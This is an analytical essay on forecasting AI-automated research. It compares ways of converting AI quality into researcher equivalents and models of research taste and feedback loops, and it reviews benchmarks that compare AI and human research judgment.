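*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses one conversion, adjusting research spending for wages to get a number of "effective" researchers. The OECD explains that this is the number of scientists the money would pay for if all of it went on hiring scientists, rather than a headcount. By this measure, keeping up the doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

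Suppose a laboratory has a budget of $100 million. It pays 250 people the standard wage of $200,000 and spends the rest on equipment. Dividing the budget by the standard wage gives 500 effective researchers. If the laboratory replaces 50 of its staff with people who earn $400,000 and spends the same amount on equipment, it still employs 250 people, but its budget rises to $110 million and the measure rises to 550. The measure therefore reflects the better staff as well as the equipment.

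This method can't distinguish better people from more expensive ones. If a bidding war doubles everyone's pay, the same 250 people with the same equipment count as 750 effective researchers. Dividing by the laboratory's own average pay would avoid that error but introduce a worse one, because hiring the 50 better people would raise average pay to $240,000 and lower the count from 500 to 458.

The quality of the workers whose pay sets the standard wage can also change. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less talented, so the wage of an equally talented graduate may have risen faster than the measured wage. The four economists therefore repeated their calculations assuming that skilled wages grew one percentage point a year faster. Over 40 years, that adjustment alone would cut an 18-fold rise in effective researchers to about 12-fold.

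Much of the spending on AI research goes to compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that no ready-made price index suits this spending, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. They suggest averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. If a third of spending goes to staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest goes to compute, which grows 3.3-fold, research input triples each year. This average still treats each new employee as equal to the existing ones. Wages also don't measure the quality of AI systems that do research, because those systems aren't paid.

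### Parallel equivalents

In Forethought's model, Davidson and Houlden measure an AI researcher's value by its effect on the pace of progress. They count an improvement in AI capabilities as one doubling of software if it speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, even if nobody runs an extra copy. The improvement's parallel equivalent is the increase in the number of copies that would speed up progress by the same amount.

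In an online discussion of the model, Davidson reasoned that even if no number of average researchers could match a genius, some number could match a researcher who is slightly above average. In Davidson's illustration, one standard deviation of skill is worth tripling the number of researchers, which speeds up progress 1.5 times. The model repeats this step, so two standard deviations are worth nine times as many researchers and a 2.25-fold speed-up. A genius who speeds up progress tenfold is 5.7 standard deviations above average and counts as about 500 average researchers.

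Davidson accepts that 500 real average researchers would not achieve this, but argues that two unrealistic assumptions in the model roughly cancel. The model converts skill into copies, and it lets extra copies help without limit. In the illustration, the copies are only an intermediate step. If tripling the researchers gives a 1.5-fold gain, the parallel exponent, λ, is about 0.37 (log 1.5 ÷ log 3), and raising 3 to that power gives back the original 1.5. The result still depends on the assumption that each further standard deviation helps as much as the one before, even beyond the best humans.

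The number of parallel equivalents matters when someone takes it literally, and it depends heavily on λ. It equals the speed-up raised to the power 1/λ. The table gives it for the survey's answer and for the factor of four that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed beforehand.

| Parallel exponent (λ) | Headcount multiple that matches a 4-fold speed-up | Headcount multiple that matches a 6.25-fold speed-up |
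|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 102 | 450 |
| 0.37 | 43 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 21 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 |

With λ at 0.37, a company would need 143,000 median researchers to keep up with 1,000 of the best. The survey's respondents probably imagined the company's compute staying the same, so the right exponent is the one for adding people without adding compute. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, this is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, which gives the largest numbers in the table. Nobody has observed a research organization growing 450-fold on fixed compute, so these figures are only what the formula implies.

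Faster thinking also speeds up progress more than extra copies do in this model. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. Matching the gain from faster thinking with copies alone would take about 290 copies per researcher, since 30 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 290.

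### What quality does to the feedback loop

Suppose that, once AI systems do the research, each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies and also makes each copy better by the equivalent of g further doublings. Research input then rises by 1 + g doublings, so L is proportional to A^(1+g). Putting this into the growth formula gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ(1+g) − β)

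Growth accelerates if λ(1 + g) > β. Since r = λ/β, the condition r > 1 becomes r(1 + g) > 1. For example, if r is 0.8, progress slows down when g is zero but speeds up when g is above 0.25. If experiment compute stays fixed, the same condition holds with λ multiplied by α, the weight on thinking.

Forethought estimates that g is about 1. Davidson and Houlden asked how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as a model trained with twice the effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2. The table shows each step of their estimate of r, with and without the gain in quality.

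| Step | Forethought's r | r without the gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Start from computer-vision data | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Count more capable models | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Add improvements made after initial training | 4 | 2 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fix the scale of the hardware | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

How quality is converted therefore determines whether the median r falls above or below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden use a log-uniform distribution for r, from one third of its median to three times its median. This gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. With a median of 0.6 and the same spread, the chance would be about 27%.

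They tried to show that the result doesn't depend on this step. Counting only improvements that make AI cheaper to run, they estimated r at between 1 and 2 and concluded that it was still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this check leaves out the last three adjustments in the table. Applying them in the same proportions would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6.

### A cross-check and its correction

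Davidson also calculated that, at the median settings, the improvement in model capability from each tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers' progress about four times as fast. At a λ of 0.6, one extra doubling of researchers per doubling of effective compute would give the same speedup, since 10^0.6 is about 4. This corresponds to a g of 1.

For comparison, Davidson combined the AI 2027 survey with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one. The first result was 1.5 times per tenfold increase in effective compute. A reader pointed out that Davidson had used the wrong survey figure, 2.5, which compared a company as it is now with one full of top researchers. Improving an AI model that does all of the research is more like moving from a company full of median researchers to one full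 of top researchers, for which the survey's figure was 6.25. Davidson accepted the correction, which raised the result to 2.2.

The corrected figure is still well below 4. At a λ of 0.6, it implies a g of about 0.57, which would lower the median r from 1.2 to about 0.94. Davidson conceded that the model may give quality too much weight, but also saw reasons to think 2.2 was too low. With the model's other assumptions, 2.2 implied that doubling effective training compute would help less than running twice as many copies, which Davidson found implausible. Greenblatt's estimate also seems to assume that part of the extra compute goes into more copies and faster thinking. The reader thought 4 was still within a reasonable range of uncertainty.

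### When copies stop helping

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra researchers don't always help. He points out that a factory with twice the inputs can at least double its output, while two research teams that do the same work produce almost nothing more than one would. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, make and test changes in order.

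In Trammell's model, the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining research limit how many researchers a field can use at once. Better tools raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly, though faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

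Trammell treats AI systems with better judgment as a separate source of speed, which is a problem for parallel equivalents. If 500 parallel equivalents are 500 copies, the ceiling may make most of them useless, but it doesn't apply if they are one much better researcher. A model that has already added the two together can't apply the ceiling only to the copies.

### Models that skip the conversion

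METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) represents improvements in AI as increases in f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so L people do as much on each one as L/(1 − f) people would if they were spread over all the tasks. Automating 90% of tasks therefore has the same effect as having 10 times as many human researchers, and automating 99% has the same effect as having 100 times as many.

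The model has no term for research taste, and humans are always the bottleneck. An AI system that does a task far better than any person therefore contributes no more to that task than one that is barely good enough. But quality still drives the feedback loop, because f rises with effective compute. Once AI does most of the tasks, 1/(1 − f) grows roughly as a fixed power, v, of effective compute. With compute fixed, progress accelerates if v times the exponent on labor exceeds β, which is the same kind of condition as Forethought's.

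Cunningham and colleagues go further and leave the form of the relationship open. They argue that the differences between human and AI researchers are too poorly understood to specify how the two combine. A forecaster needs to know only the percentage by which research productivity rises when AI capabilities improve. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. By their rough calculation, progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising.

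This approach needs no exchange rate between people and copies, but it requires measuring the gain from AI, which is also difficult. The 9% comes from engineers' work, which AI has changed much more than the choice of experiments. The figure also doesn't separate the effects of better AI, more copies and faster copies, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a company changes the mix of the three.

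### Taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures Project considers parallel workers "a much less natural unit" than the quality of research taste. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the formula for the growth of software uses two quantities in place of L:

growth rate of software = taste × experiment throughput × (software level)^(−β)

Taste is the value of the average experiment, and throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments. Raising taste from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, a 3.7-fold gain, directly multiplies the pace of progress, so coordination overhead doesn't reduce the gain.

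In the AI Futures Project's model, throughput depends on coding labor and experiment compute, neither of which can fully replace the other. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who discussed the model with its developers and published a summary, reports that even unlimited coding labor would speed up research only by a fixed factor, with a 90% range from 2 to 201. If the factor were 10, no number of coders could match an 11-fold improvement in taste. The model therefore allows gains in quality that no quantity can replace, while Forethought's does not.

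AI systems' taste rises by a constant number of human standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of experiments by about 1.5. AI systems replace the human researchers they outperform, and the company's overall taste is the average across the AI systems and the remaining humans. That average barely moves while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, then rises quickly once AI outperforms most researchers.

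### A singularity in taste alone

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* is an earlier informal argument about what would happen if AI researchers used their taste to improve their taste. If each doubling of taste takes less time than the one before, progress accelerates even with no extra compute or coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

Whether software progress accelerates while compute is fixed depends on two numbers. β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With compute fixed, taste is proportional to software raised to the power m, so the growth rate of software is proportional to software raised to the power m − β. Progress therefore accelerates if m is greater than β. One doubling of taste requires 1/m doublings of software, so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m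 − 1) times as long as the last.

With the median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone doesn't produce a singularity. It does in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, each doubling takes no more than about 70% as long as the last, which is at least as fast as in AI 2027's original forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the change from the earlier forecast to slower assumed growth in AI taste.

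An m of 0.248 means that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes experiments about 1.8 times as valuable. Davidson's figures were 4 and 2.2, but they cover everything a researcher does, including coding. The ratio m/β is about 0.79, compared with Forethought's median r of 1.2, which also includes all kinds of improvement. Much of the gap between the forecasts may therefore come from these differences in scope. In the AI Futures Project's full model, coding automation and growth in compute also contribute, so progress can speed up greatly even without a taste-only singularity. Kwa reports that, with Lifland's settings, the median time from the automation of coding to superintelligence is about five years.

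### Objections to the taste model

Kwa doubted that averaging is the right way to combine the taste of a company's staff. The best 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than 3.7 times 0.3% of the total, because they set the direction for others. Lifland agreed that another method would be better and said the team had meant to switch but ran out of time. A realistic version would have to track how much compute each person and AI system controls.

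The speedup from AI systems that match the best human researcher could depend a lot on who chooses the experiments. With the model's spread of taste, researchers on average choose experiments 1.09 times as valuable as the median researcher's, so replacing everyone with such systems speeds up progress by a factor of about 3.4. If the top tenth of researchers already choose all the experiments, the company's experiments are about 2.1 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and the same replacement speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.7. Who chooses the experiments would not affect gains beyond the level of the best human.

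Kwa also questioned the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, which implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median has ideas about 50 times as good. Lifland replied that the model also has an upper limit on taste, so growth slows, and that the 12-person survey roughly supports a constant factor within the human range. This reply is a reasonable defense of the model up to the level of the best human, but it does little to support the model beyond that level.

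The throughput estimates have a similar problem. They come from asking people about changes such as a tenfold increase in compute. Kwa pointed out that superhuman researchers might run experiments more efficiently or coordinate better, and Lifland agreed that the penalty for adding workers should ideally differ between humans and AI systems. Kwa also suggested that coding and taste may be two ends of one range of tasks, from small to large, in which case the model separates them too sharply.

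Another commenter objected to the model treating taste as a general ability that rises with effective compute. In the commenter's view, researchers learn taste by watching experiments succeed and fail, and their knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, the growth of taste depends on how many experiments a company can run, and it would slow if experiment compute were fixed. The model leaves out this dependence, so it may overstate the chance of a taste-only singularity.

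### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast for the automation of coding about a year and a half earlier, because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected. It made only small changes to the settings for what happens afterwards.

The next update from the AI Futures Project, in summer 2026, added the time needed to train new models. A company can immediately use a more efficient way of running AI, but it must usually train a new model before a better training method makes its AI researchers smarter. In the model, this delay makes very fast progress after automation less likely. Forethought had already tried a version of its own model in which companies use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed.

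The update also raised Lifland's settings for the rate at which AI taste improves and for the top-to-median ratio of human taste, after early results from a new test of AI research taste. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, chose higher values for both, and Kokotajlo kept an even faster rate of improvement.

The update did not include a new estimate of the chance of a taste-only singularity. December's formula gives a rough one if β stays at 0.315 and m rises in proportion to both the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the top-to-median ratio.

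| Settings | Rate of improvement in AI taste | Top-to-median taste ratio | Length of each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | About 4 | 11% shorter |

The calculation ignores training time, which would lengthen the doublings, but it still shows how close the median is to the threshold. Halstead's settings produce a taste-only singularity and Lifland's don't, although their top-to-median ratios differ by less than 10%, far too little for a survey of 12 people to detect. The larger disagreement is about how fast AI taste improves, which researchers can test by giving successive models the same research decisions.

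## How good is AI research judgment compared with that of human experts?

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI research taste improves, and the measurements now available give conflicting results. In one test the best model is more than twice as good as human experts, while in another AI systems reach 18% of the human level. Most of the difference comes from the tests using different definitions of good judgment.

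### Separating judgment from coding

The most direct comparison of AI and human research judgment is TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. Most tests of AI research measure judgment and programming skill together, because the same agent chooses an experiment and writes the code for it. In TasteVal, the model or person being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports the results. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a human or a model. Other AI systems check the messages to stop the Researcher from dictating code and the Coder from suggesting ideas.

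The eight tasks include choosing training text, training small language models and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private so that future models can't learn the answers in training, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher has about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's average prediction error, with each language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide how strictly to filter the plentiful languages and how often to repeat the scarce ones.

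Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and sees its score on validation data. The final score comes from test data the Researcher never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each of 20 models six times on every task. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, then worked with the same Coder and budgets, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

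### The compute multiplier

A model that reaches the expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2. The multiplier is still 2 if the model reaches a higher score in its remaining 20 hours, because the comparison stops at the lower of the two final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn report the final scores separately, on a scale from 0 for a crude first attempt to 1 for the best expert.

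When a model does worse than the experts, the multiplier is based on how long the experts took to match the model's result. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07 because the experts needed less than three hours to match what it achieved in 40.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
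| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 therefore beat the best expert attempt by more than chance would explain, while the leads of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could be due to chance. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

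The baseline is demanding in that it compares the best of about three experts on each task with a model's average. But three experts are unlikely to include anyone as good as the top researcher at a leading company. If these experts' taste varied as much as the AI Futures Project's survey suggests, the best of three would typically have about 1.4 times the median expert's taste. A one-in-a-thousand researcher would have 3.7 times the median, or about 2.6 times the baseline. By this rough conversion, Opus 5.5 is close to the best human researchers at designing and interpreting experiments on small, well-defined problems.

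### Two speeds of progress

The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores, by contrast, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration.

The table shows that the compute multiplier grew faster than the final score. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about tenfold and the score about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold and the score only 1.6-fold. A likely reason is that the last improvements on a task take a long time. If the experts spent their final 20 hours on small gains, a model that is only slightly better can match their result in half the time. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect how the experts' progress slowed over the 40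 hours rather than a sudden improvement in the models' judgment.

The compute multiplier is still the more useful number for a company that wants to reach known kinds of results faster, and it can be used directly in a growth model. The final score better indicates whether AI can get results that experts can't, and on that measure Opus 5.5 is 14% ahead.

### What TasteVal leaves out

Real research seldom comes with a clear score. To test how much the models relied on one, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed, but not how it worked, and had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score and would probably have done worse without it too.

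Both models responded by building their own test data in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Guessing what a good result would look like is part of research taste, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

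Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models succeeded through new ideas. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings
- Composed: a new combination of existing methods
- Modified: a combination in which at least one method has changed structurally
- Invented: a method with at least one component that is not in the literature

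None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. None of the human experts' submissions was Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Combining known methods is probably the best way to raise a score with 40 hours on one chip, so the absence of inventions is weak evidence about whether AI could come up with something like the transformer.

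The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored smaller gains. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the usual setup.

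### What the trend would do to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two forecasting models and called the results naive extrapolations. In one of them, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), progress can accelerate through better taste alone. That model had assumed that taste doubles about every eight points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but TasteVal's compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using the faster rate raised the model's probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved its median arrival date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

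The 51% is higher than the 38% in the December 2025 forecast because Jaffe and Sherburn used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, which assume faster improvement in AI taste than the Eli Lifland settings used for the 38%. TasteVal's effect is therefore the rise from 51% to 88%, since counting from 38% would also include the difference between the two forecasters. Lifland and Kokotajlo both advised on TasteVal's design, so the August settings may already reflect some of its early results.

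By the December formula, each doubling of taste would take about 30% less time than the one before, compared with 11% less under Kokotajlo's own settings. The 30% figure assumes that the three-month trend, which has lasted less than a year, will continue, and that AI will improve at choosing problems as fast as it improves at designing experiments. It also treats a doubling of the compute multiplier as a doubling of taste. In the AI Futures Model, doubling taste doubles the pace of progress, but doubling the speed of experiments does so only if coding never delays experiments.

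The second model is by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated that the gain from AI was 9% per point on the same index, below the 15% needed for progress to sustain itself. Adding TasteVal's trend for experiments makes progress self-sustaining over most of the range they consider plausible, if AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

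### Predicting which idea will work

A researcher who can tell in advance which idea will work doesn't need to use compute to test the others. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using 1,585 pairs of methods from AI conference papers. Each pair came from one paper that compared both methods on the same benchmarks, and the right answer was the method that won on more of them. At least one method in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

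GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, close to chance, and reasoning models such as o3 did little or no better. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers, it got 77% right. They then tested this system and 25 natural language processing researchers on 45 difficult pairs. The system chose correctly on 29, and a majority vote of five experts chose correctly on 22. Using the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised the experts' score to 27.

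The system's lead over the experts was small, at seven pairs out of 45, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction. The test does show that experts find these predictions hard, since their majority vote was no better than chance. On 35 unpublished research projects, which no model could have seen, the system got 63.6% of its predictions right.

If judgments and the true quality of ideas both follow bell curves, choosing the better of two ideas 64% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judgment and quality, and choosing it 77% of the time corresponds to about 0.75. Suppose a laboratory can test only one idea at a time and wants the ideas it tests to be as good, on average, as those of a researcher whose ideas are one standard deviation better than its own. It would need to choose each one from about 55 ideas if its judge is right 64% of the time,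 or from about seven if its judge is right 77% of the time.

Models have improved more slowly at predicting exact results than on TasteVal's main measure. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own benchmark, given the earlier results from the same run. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

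### Agreeing with expert preferences

Most important research choices have no quick result to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the right answer is the proposal that a confident researcher scored at least two points higher.

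The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most other models were close to 50%, including Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. The best model released after Fable 5 was Kimi K3, at 59%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer.

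Measured human accuracy depends heavily on how the benchmark selects its pairs. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, so they can usually recognize a better proposal only when the difference is large. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each. In the 52 pairs without them, Baig and colleagues put human accuracy at about 70% and Fable 5's at 62%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to eight. With so few pairs, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

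The models often rewarded a proposal just for answering the question it came from, although the instructions told judges not to. This has little to do with research, and it accounts for some of their errors. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 got 69% right. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

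### Resembling the papers that came later

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the choices of a whole research community as the standard for judging AI agents' research ideas. They gave the agents the literature up to the end of 2025 on machine learning systems, code generation, world models (AI systems that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They had the agents write more than 90,000 research proposals and compared these with about 11,600 papers published in the same fields between January and August 2026.

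A language model broke each paper and proposal into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The score is the share of the human papers' parts that also appear in a similar AI proposal, with rare parts counting for more. By this measure, human papers matched only about 12% of each other's content, and the AI proposals matched about 2%, or 18% of the human level. The AI proposals did somewhat better on which earlier papers they cited, at 26% of the human level. Writing many more proposals barely helped. The agents found the problems that people went on to study much more often than the methods people used.

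An AI proposal that matches no human paper could be an overlooked opportunity. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were rated furthest below the papers on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This is the study's best evidence that the agents' taste was poor and not merely different.

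The 18% still exaggerates the gap. Human papers resemble each other partly because people who published in August 2026 had read papers from earlier that year and knew about the same new models, while the agents' literature ended in 2025. The six models also included Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all smaller or cheaper than their developers' strongest models. TasteVal's results show that the difference between weaker and stronger models can be large.

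### Agents against researchers' ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with people at fixing well-known faults of language models, such as deception and flattering the user. For each of ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them on a small model in runs of about 30 minutes, and saw the scores. A method counted only if it did not damage the model's general abilities. 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to write down ideas for seven of the faults, and Chen and colleagues then carried those ideas out.

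The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. According to Anthropic, on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and left its general abilities intact, a failure that a researcher would normally notice after one experiment. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of people with AI.

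Another of their experiments is more informative about taste. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. When an agent can test an idea in half an hour, a good first idea seems to matter little, because the agent soon finds something better. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents also outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with only a weaker one's supervision. Those agents also had a score to guide them.

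### Why the results disagree

| Study | What counts as success | Results seen during the test | Best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Measured score on a set problem | After each experiment | 2.3 times the best expert's compute efficiency | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Measured score on a set problem | After each experiment, for AI only | Ahead on 7 of 7 faults | Behind on 7 of 7 |
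| Wen and colleagues | Naming the method that scored higher | None | 64% | 49% |
| Baig and colleagues | Choosing the proposal an expert prefers | None | 60% | 77% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Resembling papers published later | None | 18% of the human level | 100% by definition |

Differences between models explain some of this, especially for IdeaTaste, but not the conflicting results of TasteVal and TASTE, which both tested Opus 5. It was slightly ahead of the best experts at running experiments, with a multiplier of 1.29, but no better than chance at predicting which proposals experts would like.

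AI does best where a measured result defines success and arrives quickly. On such problems, a model with mediocre judgment can still do well by trying things and learning from the scores. Working this way is a real research skill, and much of the work of improving AI training relies on it. But performance fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, which suggests that the skill carries over only partly to problems where researchers have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

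When people decide what counts as success, a low score can mean either bad judgment or a different opinion. Experts predicted results with about chance accuracy, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred in TASTE would have led to better research. A model would lose points for correctly judging a fashionable idea to be weak. However, agreement among independent experts is some evidence of quality, and the poor reviews of AI proposals that matched no human paper are some evidence that those proposals were weak. The tests of preference and resemblance are therefore noisy evidence that AI has a real weakness, probably in choosing which problems and methods are worth pursuing when no score is available.

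Settling the question would require carrying out the proposals and seeing which ones succeed. The proposals in TASTE were modeled on human-written ones that assume four months of work by one or two people and up to $15,000 of compute a month. Carrying out all 50 on those terms could cost $3 million in compute alone, and someone would still have to judge which results mattered.

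## With a fixed compute budget, is a stronger model better than more copies?

A company that uses AI systems for research can spend its compute on a few runs of its strongest model or on many runs of a cheaper one. The cheap runs amount to best-of-n: make n attempts at a problem and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

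1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. The formula is correct only if the attempts are independent, and a success is useful only if somebody can recognize it.

Suppose one attempt by the strong model uses as much compute as ten attempts by the weak one.

| Problem | Weak model, one attempt | Weak model, ten attempts | Strong model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 3% | 26% | 20% |
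| Harder | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

For the same compute, ten copies of the weak model are more likely than one strong model to solve the easier problem, but not the harder one. When the chances are small, ten attempts are nearly ten times as likely to succeed as one, so the copies do better roughly when the strong model is less than ten times as likely to succeed per attempt as the weak one. It is about seven times as likely on the easier problem and 50 times as likely on the harder one. Matching one strong attempt on the harder problem would take 51 weak attempts, which use about five times the compute.

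A bigger budget doesn't change which model does better on each problem. With ten times the budget, the weak model solves the easier problem 95% of the time and the strong model 89%, while on the harder problem they succeed 10% and 40% of the time. The better choice depends on how fast the strong model's advantage grows with difficulty. In the search model for human researchers, it grew quickly, from seven ordinary attempts to 290.

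Two experiments from 2024 fit this pattern. Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open model from DeepSeek attempt a set of real software bugs up to 250 times each. A single attempt fixed about 16% of the bugs. With up to 250 attempts, at least one worked for 56% of the bugs, compared with 43% for a single attempt by the best system of the time. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model given extra computation while answering could beat a model about 14 times as large on math problems the small model could sometimes solve. The extra computation helped little on the hardest problems.

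### Copies that fail together

If every bug in Brown's test had been equally hard, with a 16% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have fixed about 58% of them and 250 would have fixed practically all. It took 250 attempts to reach 56% because the model could fix some bugs easily but almost never fixed others.

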